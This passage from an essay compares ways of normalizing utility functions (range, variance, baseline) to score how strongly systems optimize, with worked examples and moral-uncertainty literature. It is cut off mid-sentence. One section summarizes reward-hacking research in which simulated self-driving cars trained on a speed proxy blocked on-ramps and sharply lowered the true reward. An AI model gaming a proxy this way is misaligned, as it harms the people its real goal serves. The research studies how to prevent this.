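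Economists have known about this weakness from the beginning. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024) reports that Arrow called the zero-one rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because of it. Under the rule, adding an option can reverse a group's choice between two others. Suppose Alice prefers r to t with a strength of 0.6 and Bob prefers t to r with 0.5, so the group chooses r. Now add an option that Alice likes so much that her range doubles. Her preference for r over t falls to 0.3 and the group switches to t, although neither person has changed their mind about r or t. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that such reversals are arguably unsatisfactory.

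The rule fails if a goal has no best outcome. Fleurbaey and Zuber give the example of income, which has no upper limit. If a trading program values every extra dollar equally, its utility function has an infinite range, so any finite profit would score zero.

Dhillon and Mertens avoid the problem by assuming a "universal" set of options that already includes everyone's best and worst, so nobody can add anything more extreme later. On this view, B's correct score was always 0.035, and 0.35 was wrong because it left out crashes. That is consistent, but it makes every score depend on the outcomes we know least about. If the crash is worth −190 instead of −90, B's score halves again, and we couldn't learn which figure is right from any record of its deliveries.

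We could instead count only the outcomes that have some chance of happening by default, but this would break the continuity requirement. If the crash has zero probability, it drops out and B's score returns to 0.35, but a new estimate of one in a billion would bring the score back down to about 0.035. Estimates of small probabilities are rarely good enough to tell one in a billion from zero. In models that give every outcome a positive default probability, like that of Cross and colleagues, the rule excludes nothing.

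A more promising reply is to measure the range from the expected utility of the system's worst available policy to that of its best. If B's policies run from losing every parcel to delivering every parcel on time, and none can cause the crash, the range is 10 and the score is again 0.35. A tiny chance of a crash under some policy now changes the range only slightly, because it changes that policy's expected utility only slightly. But if one of B's available policies would certainly cause the crash, the range is still 100, even if B would never choose that policy.

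This version also changes what the score measures. It now measures how well a machine uses the options it has, which even a weak machine can do perfectly. Suppose a machine with A's goal can only raise the probability of a good outcome from 50% to 51% or lower it to 49%. Its achievable expected utilities run from 4.9 to 5.1. If it chooses its best policy, it gains 0.1 out of a range of 0.2 and scores 0.5, which is more than A. Yet it has moved only 1% of the probability, so the limit from total variation no longer holds.

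Gonczarowski and Segev propose a different fix, which measures each person's range only over the *Pareto frontier*, the options and gambles for which no alternative makes one person better off without making another worse off. An outcome that everyone hates is not on the frontier, so adding it does not change anyone's range. They prove that six axioms uniquely determine this unit, up to a constant factor.

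Taking each system's range over the Pareto frontier works well for groups, but not for a single system. A single system has no one to compromise with, so its frontier contains only its best outcome and its range is zero. Treating A and B as a group of two doesn't help, because B's deliveries don't affect A's games. Both can have their best outcome at once, so neither has any range on the frontier.

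### Goals with the same extremes and different middles

The philosopher Ted Lockhart introduced range normalization into the study of moral uncertainty in 2000 with his Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. Under this principle, the maximum rightness of the actions in any given situation should be the same for every theory, and so should the minimum, except for theories under which all the actions are equally right.

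Amartya Sen had already objected that other scales are just as symmetrical as the zero-one rule. One such scale gives the worst option 0 and makes the utilities of all options sum to 1. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why Lockhart equalizes the maximum and the minimum rather than, for example, the maximum and the mean. These objections show that fairness alone doesn't favor range normalization over the alternatives, but they don't show that it is wrong.

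Lockhart normalizes within each situation, which causes two further problems. First, pairwise choices can be cyclic. When there are only two options, any theory that prefers one gives it 1 and the other 0, however small the difference, so the option favored by theories with more total credence wins. If someone divides their credence equally among three theories that rank three options as X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. Second, a decision about a small lie has the same stakes under a utilitarian theory as under a theory that strictly forbids lying. Normalizing once over a wider set of options avoids both problems. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives separate axioms for rules that depend on the menu and rules that depend on the whole setting.

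But a wider set doesn't help with the distribution of outcomes between the extremes. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord show that range normalization follows from one way of measuring distance between theories, but they reject range normalization because of cases like Sophie's. Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible result is worth ten billion happy lives and the worst is as bad as ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which every action is either permitted or forbidden, and lying is forbidden. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

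Under range normalization, a lie lowers the absolutist theory's value by its full range of 1. If a happy life counts as 1, a life of agony counts as −1, and Sophie's family has five members, then saving them is worth 5 out of the utilitarian theory's range of 20 billion, or 0.00000000025. After weighting by credence, the case against lying is about 40 million times as strong as the case for it. Even with a credence of 0.000001% in absolutism, Sophie would have to tell the truth. The absolutist theory has this much influence because almost every choice it forbids lowers its value by the whole range, whereas most of the utilitarian theory's range covers events that Sophie will never affect.

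Range normalization can give very different scores to two AI systems that shift the same amount of probability. Suppose the first system's usual outcomes are worth 49 and 51, with extremes of 0 and 100 that almost never occur, while the second system's only outcomes are worth 0 and 100. Each starts with even odds between its two usual outcomes and makes the better one certain. Both shift half of the probability, but normalized expected utility rises by 0.01 for the first system and 0.5 for the second.

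A defender of range normalization can accept this result. The objection in Sophie's case is that one theory has too much influence over a joint decision, and these machines make no joint decision. The range is much better suited to measuring how much of what was at stake a machine secured than how effectively it steers toward what it prefers. The first machine secured very little of what was at stake, so 0.01 is a fair score for that. But both machines changed the odds by the same amount, so a fifty-fold difference between their scores is hard to defend as a measure of steering.

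Different attitudes to risk have a similar effect. Suppose two investment programs can end up with $0, $50 or $100. A risk-neutral program values these at 0, 0.5 and 1, and a cautious one values them at 0, 0.8 and 1. If both turn a guaranteed $50 into $100, the neutral program scores 0.5 and the cautious one 0.2. If both turn a guaranteed $0 into $50, the neutral program scores 0.5 and the cautious one 0.8. Fleurbaey and Zuber object to such reversals between people, because the point at which priority switches from the cautious person to the bolder one depends on the exact shape of their utility functions.

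Defenders of the zero-one rule, such as John Isbell and Uzi Segal, reply that it treats everyone's best outcome as equal for the purpose of the decision, as a matter of fairness, without implying that the best outcome feels the same to everyone. Fleurbaey and Zuber instead propose equalizing the value of an extra dollar to a person at the poverty line. People can share such a reference point because they all use money, but a game-playing program and a delivery planner have no common outcome at which to match their scales.

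## Variance normalization: one standard deviation as the unit

*Variance normalization* uses each utility function's standard deviation as its unit, so that every goal has a standard deviation of 1 and therefore a variance of 1. To calculate the standard deviation, we take the difference between each outcome's utility and the average, square the differences, average the squares and take the square root. Unlike the range, the standard deviation depends on every outcome and on how likely each one is.

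If the weights are the default probabilities, a system's score is the number of standard deviations by which it raises expected utility. System A's default average is 5 and each of its outcomes is 5 away from that, so its standard deviation is 5 and its score is 4.5/5 = 0.90. System B's default average is 6 and its outcomes are 6, 0, 2 and 4 away. The squares of those distances average 14, so the standard deviation is 3.74 and the score is 3.5/3.74 = 0.935. B is slightly ahead, although A led by 0.45 to 0.35 under range normalization. Both goals have a range of 10, but three of B's four outcomes are worth between 6 and 10, so B's default results vary less and each point of gain counts for more.

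This unit also works better for the crash that never happens. Adding an outcome worth −90 with a default probability of zero doesn't change B's standard deviation, and a probability of one in a billion changes it only in the sixth decimal place. B's score therefore stays at 0.935 in both cases. But at one in a thousand, the crash would raise the standard deviation from 3.74 to 4.8, because squaring gives distant outcomes a lot of weight.

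### Equal say

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defend variance normalization with a principle they call *equal say*, under which moral theories held with equal credence should have equal influence on a decision.

Choosing units so that two theories agree at one population size can favor one of them from the start. Suppose someone finds average utilitarianism much more credible than total utilitarianism, and sets the units so that the two agree about worlds with only one person. Total utilitarianism would still settle almost every real decision about population, because in a world of billions its stakes would be far larger than those of average utilitarianism. If the units matched at worlds with 10^100 people instead, average utilitarianism would settle almost everything.

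One objection is that we owe fairness to people, not theories, and that a theory should have little influence when little is at stake according to it. The three philosophers disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say shows how they really compare. They think equal say still matters to people who don't want a barely credible theory with enormous stakes to decide everything, or who need a common scale where none exists.

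Some rules fail a simple test because they give a theory and its exact opposite unequal influence. For example, one theory might value nine options at 10 and one at 0, while its opposite values nine at 0 and one at 10. Sepielli suggested using the distance from the average to the best option as the unit. That distance is 1 for the first theory and 9 for its opposite, so the first gets nine times as much influence. Sen's scale has the reverse bias. The range and the standard deviation treat the two theories alike, but the range fails in cases like Sophie's.

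Three measures of spread do well on all of these cases:

- the standard deviation
- the *mean deviation from the median*, which is the average distance between an option and the median option
- the *mean absolute difference*, which is the average distance between two options picked at random

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord have no clear intuition about which of these is best, so they look for formal arguments.

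### Distance from indifference

A theory that values all options equally has no influence on a decision. In the geometric argument, a theory's influence is therefore the distance of its utility function from indifference. With only two options, X and Y, we can draw each utility function as a point on a graph whose axes are the value of X and the value of Y. The indifferent functions form the diagonal line where the two values are equal.

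| Theory | Value of X | Value of Y | Nearest indifferent point | Straight-line distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | −4 | 1 | (−1.5, −1.5) | 3.54 | 2.5 |
| T2 | 3 | 4 | (3.5, 3.5) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| T3 | 4 | 1 | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.12 | 1.5 |

The diagonal represents indifference between X and Y, and the point on it nearest to a theory has both coordinates equal to that theory's average value. T1 starts five times as far from the diagonal as T2. To give the theories equal weight, we keep each theory's average and rescale its values around that average so that their standard deviation is 1. T1 becomes (−2.5, −0.5), T2 becomes (2.5, 4.5) and T3 becomes (3.5, 1.5). Y is now 2 higher than X under T1 and T2, and 2 lower under T3.

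When a decision has only two options, every rule of this kind erases differences in strength, so normalizing separately for each decision produces cycles like those under Lockhart's principle. The three philosophers therefore prefer to set the unit once, over all the decisions a person might face.

With more options, the result depends on how we measure distance:

- Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line kind, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The nearest indifferent function is at the mean, and the rule is variance normalization.
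- If distance is the largest single difference, the nearest indifferent function is halfway between the best and worst options. The distance is half the range, so the rule is range normalization.
- If distance is the sum of the differences, the nearest indifferent function is at the median, and the rule equalizes the mean deviation from the median.

The argument for Euclidean distance is that it treats all directions in the space alike, but MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that it is "not obviously correct". Durand and colleagues arrived at the same scale by appealing to symmetry, but warned against using it to compare people.

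The proof in the paper's appendix also mistakenly equates Euclidean distance with the standard deviation. The distance is actually the standard deviation times the square root of the number of options, which for T1 is 2.5 × √2 = 3.54. The factor cancels when every theory ranks the same number of options, but not when the numbers differ. Suppose A's designer describes each of its four outcomes in 100 equally likely variants. The standard deviation is still 5, but the Euclidean distance rises from 10 to 100, so a score based on it would fall to a tenth just because the description is more detailed. Weighting each squared difference by the outcome's probability solves this, since the weights sum to 1 however finely we divide the outcomes. The distance then equals the standard deviation, though it also depends on the weights.

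### The power to change a decision

The other argument for variance normalization comes from the study of elections. A voter's *voting power* is the probability that their vote decides the result if every combination of the other votes is equally likely. In the version for moral theories, a person scores each option by its average normalized value across theories, weighted by credence, and picks the highest. A theory's voting power is the probability that shifting a tiny amount of credence, p, to that theory changes the choice.

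The answer depends on where the other credences lie, so the theorem makes assumptions that represent ignorance about them:

- Relabeling the options doesn't change the probability of any pattern of overall scores.
- The probability density of these patterns is above zero almost everywhere.
- The chance that an option is available doesn't depend on which other options are.

Two technical conditions keep the probabilities smooth and the averages finite.

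Suppose the theory values X above Y by d, but Y currently has the highest overall score and leads X by a gap g. After the shift, Y's lead is (1 − p)·g − p·d. X overtakes Y if g is smaller than p·d/(1 − p), which is roughly p·d when p is tiny. By the first assumption, a gap this close to zero is equally likely for every pair of options in a decision of a given size, so the chance that the theory changes the choice is proportional to d. Summed over all pairs, this chance is proportional to the mean absolute difference, so theories with the same mean absolute difference are equally likely to change the decision.

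But changing a decision about a pinprick matters much less to a utilitarian than changing one about a million deaths. We can account for this by multiplying the chance of each change by its benefit according to the theory, which is also d. The result is proportional to d², so a preference five times as strong brings 25 times the expected benefit. The average squared difference between two options picked at random is always twice the variance (for B's four outcomes it is 28, and the variance is 14), so theories with the same variance get equal expected benefit. The theorem requires the benefit to be measured in the same normalized unit that the person uses to decide.

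Counting the benefit is sensible, but the assumption about relabeling is hard to accept. It makes an overall ranking that puts torture above a harmless joke as likely as one that puts the joke above torture. Most moral theories agree on comparisons like that, so a little extra credence in one theory can change only the contested comparisons. A unit that gave theories equal power over contested choices could be quite different from the standard deviation.

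MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively choose variance normalization because it is the only rule that both arguments support. For Systems A and B, the choice affects the ranking:

| Unit | A's unit | B's unit | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 3.74 | 0.90 | 0.935 |
| Mean deviation from the median | 5 | 3 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
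| Mean absolute difference | 5 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.875 |

A leads if theories should have an equal chance of changing a decision, and B leads if they should have an equal expected benefit. Neither system's behavior is evidence about which interpretation of equal say is right.

### Machines that weigh moral theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied variance normalization to programs that learn from numerical rewards. Each moral theory supplies its own reward function, and the program estimates the total future reward of each action under each theory. In *variance voting*, the program subtracts from each estimate the theory's average over the available actions, divides by the theory's standard deviation, and multiplies by the credence given to the theory. It then adds the results across theories and takes the action with the highest total.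 The variance is averaged over the situations the program encounters, so a theory can have more at stake in some situations than in others.

They also derived the rule from a voting budget. Every theory has the same budget, each vote uses up the square of its size, and the votes must be a rescaled version of the theory's values. Centering the votes on the mean uses the least of the budget, and the largest votes the budget allows are the centered values divided by the standard deviation. If each vote used up its absolute size instead, the same steps would center the votes on the median and divide by the mean absolute deviation from it. Squaring the votes plays the same role here as Euclidean distance does in the geometric argument, so this derivation adds little independent support.

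The experiments used small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the program flips a switch, which diverts the trolley into one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, so it assigns −X to doing nothing and −1 to flipping the switch. A deontological theory counts only harm the program causes, so it assigns 0 and −1.

When Ecoffet and Lehman changed the deontological penalty from −1 to −10, a program that added up the rewards weighted by credence made different decisions, while variance voting made the same ones. As the number of people on the main track rose, variance voting also flipped the switch at lower credences in utilitarianism.

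Another version let the program compromise by diverting the trolley into two people instead of pushing a large man in front of it. Variance voting chose the compromise when the credences were similar. Nash voting, the main alternative, trains a separate agent for each theory to spend a voting budget strategically. In the basic versions of these problems, its choices did not depend on the size of the stakes, and it never chose a compromise.

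Variance voting did worse when the program could also trigger a "doomsday", worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. Neither theory ever favored this action, but under variance voting, adding it made the program do nothing in many cases where it had previously flipped the switch. Adding it did not affect Nash voting.

In a simplified calculation where each episode is a single choice and X is spread evenly between 1 and 10, doomsday raises utilitarianism's standard deviation from 2.6 to 140, but deontology's only from 0.5 to 4.5. With ten people on the track, the program then flips the switch only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 78%, up from 37% without doomsday. Because the calculation weights all options equally, even an action that nobody would take affects the unit.

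The units also depend on the program's own behavior, which determines the situations it encounters. Ecoffet and Lehman describe a case with two equally credible theories where learning never settles for this reason. Choosing one action makes the theories' variances 1,252 and 1,300, which switches the vote to the other action. By symmetry, choosing that action switches the vote back. A measure of optimization can avoid this by calculating the standard deviation under the default distribution, as is necessary under the theorem on the six requirements.

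These experiments illustrate how the rule works, but they are too simple to show how it would perform in realistic settings, and each plot comes from a single training run.

Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* raises a more general problem. Variance normalization sometimes recommends a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person finds at all credible. This can happen only if the units or credences change between choices. Otherwise, the worse series would have a lower weighted total, and a person who plans ahead would not choose it.

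Later work on morally uncertain machines addresses other parts of the problem. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) combines models built on different ethical theories. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) treats the combination as a social welfare problem and focuses on theories that dominate decisions despite low credence. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) avoids a common unit by ranking theories and always giving priority to the higher-ranked one, but theories of equal rank must still be compared some other way. *Accounting for Context* (2026) examines how credences should depend on context.

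### A limit on the score

Like the range-normalized score, the variance-normalized score has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the goal. The limit comes from the *chi-squared divergence* of the achieved distribution q from the default p:

χ²(q, p) = the sum over all outcomes x of (q(x) − p(x))² / p(x).

Dividing by p(x) gives more weight to probability shifted to outcomes that were unlikely by default. The score cannot exceed the square root of χ².

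To prove this, let v be the system's utility function, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under p. The score is the sum of (q(x) − p(x))·v(x), which we can write as the sum of

[(q(x) − p(x)) / √p(x)] × [√p(x)·v(x)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of such products is at most the square root of the sum of the squared first factors times the square root of the sum of the squared second factors. The first of these sums of squares is χ², and the second is the variance of v, which is 1.

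A changes the probability of each outcome by 0.225, so its χ² is 4 × 0.225²/0.25 = 0.81. The square root, 0.90, is the limit on A's score, and A reaches it. B's χ² is 1.5, with a square root of 1.22, and its score of 0.935 is 76% of that limit. This percentage is the correlation, under the default, between an outcome's utility and the factor by which the system multiplied its probability. A's correlation is 1 because it multiplied the probability of both good outcomes by 1.9 and of both bad ones by 0.1. B's is lower because it made lost parcels and day-late parcels equally rare, although one is much worse than the other. B therefore changed the distribution more than A did, but a smaller share of its change served its goal.

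Research on *reward hacking*, in which a system pursues a proxy, or stand-in, for the real goal so hard that the real goal suffers, uses the same unit to compare two goals. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under an ordinary "base" policy, such as typical human driving. It measures gains on both rewards in standard deviations under that policy, calculated over the states a system visits and the actions it takes rather than over final outcomes.

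In one traffic simulation, average speed was a proxy for short commutes. Self-driving cars trained on it blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely, and the true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. Training with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence from the base policy instead raised the true reward to −1,150.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for the true gain. If the correlation is r and the proxy score is s, the gain on the true reward, in standard deviations, is at least

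r·s − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − s²).

The limit on the score ensures that the number under the last root is never negative. Suppose the goals of A and B were proxies, each with a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. A's guaranteed true gain would be 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72, because its score reaches the limit and the last term disappears. B's would be 0.27, despite its higher proxy score, because the extra change that did nothing for the proxy could have harmed the true goal.

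The guarantee covers only systems whose behavior the base policy sometimes produces. If a system does something the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the correlation gives no information about the true reward for that behavior.

### Rare successes

The limit from total variation can't exceed 1, but the limit from χ² can be arbitrarily high, and so can the score. Suppose a goal has two outcomes, failure worth 0 and success worth 1, and success has a default probability of 0.001. The standard deviation is √(0.001 × 0.999) = 0.0316. A system that always succeeds gains 0.999, so it scores 0.999/0.0316 = 31.6. If the default probability of success is ε, the score for certain success is

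√((1 − ε)/ε).

When ε is one in a million, the score is 1,000, and it grows without limit as ε approaches zero. A perfect version of A would score only 1, because its default already succeeds half the time.

Giving rarer successes higher scores is reasonable up to a point, but with random action as the default, very simple machines can get enormous scores. A program that types a stored password of eight lowercase letters scores about 457,000, because random typing would produce it once in 26^8 attempts. A system that achieves a one-in-a-million result only 1% of the time scores 10, ten times as much as a flawless version of A.

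The rule also gives much higher scores for creating rare successes than for preventing rare disasters. If a disaster has a default probability of 0.001 and a safety system eliminates it, the gain is 0.001 of the range and the score is 0.032. A system that makes a one-in-a-thousand success certain scores about a thousand times as high, although both systems guarantee the best possible outcome.

These large values make sense for a joint decision. If a theory assigns value to only one option in a thousand, most decisions don't affect it, so giving it equal influence overall requires giving it a lot of influence when that option comes up. When measuring optimization, we have no such reason to make scores rise so steeply with rarity, and rarity is also what we can estimate least well. If an estimate of ε is too low by a factor of 100, the score is too high by a factor of about 10.

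## Baseline normalization: progress from a default toward the best achievable

Baseline normalization takes its unit from the task the system faces. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that an agent's job is, in a sense, to move the outcome from what a random policy yields to what the best policy yields, where a *policy* is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. Armstrong's favorite rule, *mean-max* normalization, sets the distance between those two points to 1:

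score = gain / (best expected utility − default expected utility).

System A scores 4.5/(10 − 5) = 0.90 and System B scores 3.5/(10 − 6) = 0.875, so A is slightly ahead. (The mean absolute difference happened to give the same two scores, but for most goals the two units differ.)

B's score of 0.875 means that, by B's own goal, its result is exactly as good as an 87.5% chance of the best achievable outcome and a 12.5% chance of the default. A system that only matches the default scores 0, and one that achieves the best outcome scores 1.

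In *normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong describes most normalizations as the amount of utility an agent would give up to gain control. The agent takes control from an enemy who wants exactly the opposite in range normalization, and from a random process in mean-max normalization. Armstrong doubts that the worst case should matter, and worries that a unit based on it invites extortion. Mean-max normalization ignores the worst outcome unless it can happen under the default, so adding B's impossible crash leaves the score at 0.875.

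The rule also treats rare successes and rare disasters more evenly than variance normalization does. Making a one-in-a-thousand success certain and eliminating a one-in-a-thousand disaster both score 1, whereas they scored 31.6 and 0.032 with the standard deviation as the unit. But the program that types a stored password also scores 1, as does a flawless version of A, so the score measures how completely a system succeeds, not how unlikely the success was. Negative scores have no fixed lower limit, so a system that makes the one-in-a-thousand disaster certain scores −999.

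Bargaining theorists use the same scale. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that the solution Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 sets each person's utility to 0 if the talks fail and 1 at the best result that person could get. The solution then gives everyone the same score, as high as possible. If Alice could gain at most 3 and Bob at most 2, and the only possible deals are mixtures of those two extremes, each gets half of their maximum. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) also measures people against their best possible outcomes, but derives a different rule, relative utilitarian bargaining, from its axioms.

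In bargaining, any party can walk away, and the baseline is what happens if one does. A system measured on its own has no such obvious fallback, so we have to choose a baseline for it.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose that without a planner, nobody sends out the vans and every parcel is lost. Suppose also that the company's old software achieves an expected utility of 8 and a human dispatcher achieves 9. B's expected utility is 9.5 and its best outcome is worth 10, which gives these scores:

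| Baseline | Its expected utility | B's score | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | 0.95 | How much of the possible benefit do we get by having a planner at all? |
| Random choice | 6 | 0.875 | How much better than chance does the planner choose? |
| Status quo (old software) | 8 | 0.75 | How much of the remaining room for improvement does switching to B use? |
| Human dispatcher | 9 | 0.50 | How much of the room above human performance does B use? |

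B makes the same deliveries in every row. A better baseline makes the score more sensitive because it is closer to the best achievable result. If the dispatcher achieved 9.6 instead of 9, B would score −0.25, although it is only 0.1 behind the dispatcher on a scale of 10.

In the comments on Altair's essay *mathematical measures of optimization power*, Altair and a commenter debated random choice and inaction as baselines. The commenter proposed replacing the system's output with noise. For an AI that can affect the world only through a network cable, the baseline would be the average outcome when every possible signal is equally likely. This separates the quality of a system's choices from its physical power. Nerve damage that stops someone from raising an arm doesn't make them less intelligent, and it doesn't lower their score on this measure, because random signals from their brain wouldn't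 raise the arm either.

Altair objected that random output can be very destructive. A car with random controls swerves and hits things, while a car without a driver stays still, so even a terrible driver looks good compared with random steering. The commenter replied that random steering is exactly what zero intelligence at the wheel would look like. Both are right, because the default should depend on what we want to measure. Random choice is a suitable default for measuring how well a system selects among its options. To measure what the system's presence changes, it makes more sense to compare against inaction, which is why some penalties for side effects use inaction as their baseline.

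Altair also pointed out that many processes we might call optimizers, such as natural selection, have no clear list of outputs to randomize. The commenter suggested comparing an evolved genome with a random sequence of DNA, or comparing a population that kept certain mutations with hypothetical populations that kept a random selection of them. Almost no random sequence of DNA produces a living thing, so the first baseline gives selection credit for everything that makes an organism work, while the second gives it credit only for recent changes.

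Even for a machine with a fixed list of outputs, "random" is ambiguous. Armstrong came to see this as a serious problem in his 2019 post *Best utility normalisation method to date?*. If a machine gets option A by typing "A" and option B by typing a longer code, random typing selects A more often, but a random choice between the options selects each equally often. Adding a duplicate option also shifts the average. If B's designer lists on-time delivery twice and gives all five entries equal weight, the default rises from 6 to 6.8, and B's score falls from 0.875 to 0.84 even though its deliveries haven't changed. We can prevent this by splitting the original option's probability between it and its duplicates, but then we have to justify the original probabilities.

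Mean-max normalization handles one kind of irrelevant detail better than variance normalization over policies. Suppose a machine chooses between two options worth 0 and 10. The average is 5, the best is 10 and the standard deviation is 5. Now suppose the machine first sees a form printed in blue or black ink, with equal probability, and can base its choice on the color. It has four policies, with expected utilities of 0, 5, 5 and 10. The average and the best stay the same, but the standard deviation falls to 3.54, even though the color doesn't affect utility. More irrelevant details would lower it further. The standard deviation over outcomes, which is used in the scores for A and B, doesn't have this problem.

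More fundamentally, Armstrong objects that a random policy includes actions no sensible agent would consider. The 2019 post therefore replaces it with a *random dictator*. To weigh several goals, we pick one at random, according to its probability, and follow the best policy for that goal. The baseline for each goal is its expected utility under this procedure. The procedure never takes an action that is bad for every goal, and duplicates don't affect the baseline.

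But using the random dictator as the default counts probable goals twice, as Armstrong acknowledges. Suppose one goal has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the best policy for each goal scores 1 on that goal and 0 on the other. The random dictator gives them expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.1. These fall short of the best achievable by 0.1 and 0.9, so normalization multiplies the first goal's utility by 10 and the second's by 1.11. When the normalized utilities are weighted by probability, the first goal counts 81 times as much as the second instead of 9 times.

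The random dictator is unusable as a baseline for measuring a single system. If the system's own goal is the only one on the list, the baseline is already the best policy and the unit is zero. If we add other goals, the system's score depends on which ones we add.

### Dividing by the baseline's own value

Altair's 2012 essay starts from a different intuition. Altair wanted a measure that is positive when expected utility is rising, and under which constant optimizing power makes expected utility grow exponentially, because optimizers can improve themselves and so get better and better returns. The resulting formula is the rate of change of expected utility divided by its absolute value. For a complete change from default to achieved distribution, the equivalent is

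gain / |default expected utility|.

This works like a percentage increase in income. A scores 4.5/5 = 0.90 and B scores 3.5/6 = 0.58. Adding 100 to A's utilities doesn't change its preferences, but it raises the default to 105 and cuts the score to 4.5/105 = 0.043. Subtracting 5 makes the default 0 and the score undefined. A commenter who suggested a similar formula withdrew it because it makes no sense when the average is zero or negative, and recommended dividing by the standard deviation of the options' expected utilities instead.

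Altair knew that the formula requires a natural zero and argued that having no resources provides one, because a system without resources can't do anything. Another commenter replied that this confuses how good the world is now with the resources for improving it later. A system can have no resources in a world that already suits it perfectly, and its preferences don't imply that such a world has zero utility.

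If having no resources is a meaningful reference point, we can subtract its utility from the default's. This works even without a natural zero, because any constant added to the utility function cancels. Altair's formula already does this when the worst outcome is worth 0, and it then gives the same result as *mean-min* normalization, which sets the distance from the worst outcome to the default at 1. The mean-min scores of A and B are therefore 0.90 and 0.58, and adding 100 to every utility doesn't change them.

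Armstrong sees no meaning in mean-min normalization, since agents don't try to cover the distance from complete disaster to a random policy. But that distance is a reasonable unit for damage. A system that moves the outcome from the default to the worst possible scores −1 under mean-min normalization, just as one that reaches the best possible outcome scores 1 under mean-max.

### A goal and its opposite

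Mean-max normalization uses the unit that Sepielli suggested, which MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord rejected because it treats a theory and its opposite unequally. The same asymmetry appears when B is compared with a saboteur who wants parcels to be lost and whose utilities are B's multiplied by −1. The default is 4 below B's best outcome but 6 above its worst, so B's unit is 4 and the saboteur's is 6. If B raises its expected utility by 3.5 from the default, it scores 0.875, but a saboteur who lowers it by the same amount scores only 0.58.

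This is a defect in a joint decision. Someone who thought the two goals equally likely to be right should be indifferent between them, since whatever one gains the other loses, but mean-max normalization counts B's goal 1.5 times as much as the other. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* says there is no apparent reason to treat unlikely, extremely good outcomes differently from unlikely, extremely bad ones.

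There is a case for baseline normalization when the aim is to measure achievement. B and the saboteur start from the same default, a random planner that already delivers three parcels in four, so B has less left to do than the saboteur. If both succeed completely, both score 1, and it is hard to see why the saboteur should get more or less credit than B.

The asymmetry is a problem if the two systems work against each other and we want to know which pushes harder on the same deliveries. If they push with equal effect, the expected utility stays at 6, and a good measure should assign the same size to each system's separate effort. Normalizing by the range or the standard deviation does this, but mean-max normalization doesn't.

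### Choosing the target

Suppose B's designer adds an outcome, worth 100, in which parcels arrive the moment customers order them. No planner can bring this about, but if it counts as B's best outcome, B's unit grows from 4 to 94 and its score falls from 0.875 to 0.037. Impossible successes can therefore distort a mean-max score, though impossible disasters can't. Goals with no upper limit cause the same problem as under range normalization.

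Armstrong avoids this by defining the best as the highest expected utility that any available policy can reach. "Available" still needs a definition. In the following example, the default is random choice and B's gain is 3.5 throughout, but the targets vary:

| Target | Its expected utility | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best conceivable outcome | 100 | 0.037 |
| Best outcome on the original list | 10 | 0.875 |
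| Best achievable with these vans and roads | 9.9 | 0.90 |
| Best achievable with the planner's own abilities | 9.6 | 0.97 |
| Human dispatcher | 9 | 1.17 |

If the target is the best conceivable outcome, the score measures how close the world comes to satisfying the goal. With the best achievable outcome as the target, B is no longer penalized for traffic that no planner could avoid. If the target also accounts for the planner's limited abilities, the score measures how fully B uses the abilities it has. Human performance, the target used in human-normalized scores for game-playing programs, is useful for judging whether B could replace a person, and B can exceed that target.

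The best achievable policy is often hard to find. One commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that searching all possible policies is usually infeasible, and recommended normalizing by some form of variance because we can estimate it from a sample. A random sample is a poor guide to the best policy if only one policy in a billion comes close to it. Evaluators then have to use the best policy anyone has found so far, and all the old scores fall whenever someone finds a better one.

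Another commenter proposed using the distance from the *achieved* result to the best as the unit, but withdrew the idea as a way of weighing moral theories because a theory would gain weight as outcomes improved by its own standard. As a measure of optimization, it would divide the gain by the remaining distance, so A would score 4.5/0.5 = 9 and B 3.5/0.5 = 7. If A's success rate rose from 95% to 99%, its score would rise from 9 to 49, which may appeal to someone who thinks the last few percentage points are the hardest. But the unit would depend on what the system achieves, which violates linearity, and a perfect system would have an infinite score.

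A target based on the system's own abilities has a different drawback. Two systems with the same goal and default no longer share a unit, so the ratio of their scores can differ from the ratio of their gains. The weak machine from the discussion of the range can gain only 0.1, but it would score 1 for doing so, which is higher than A's score. Such a score may still show how hard a system optimizes relative to its abilities.

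### Language models measured against their own abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to measure exactly this. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

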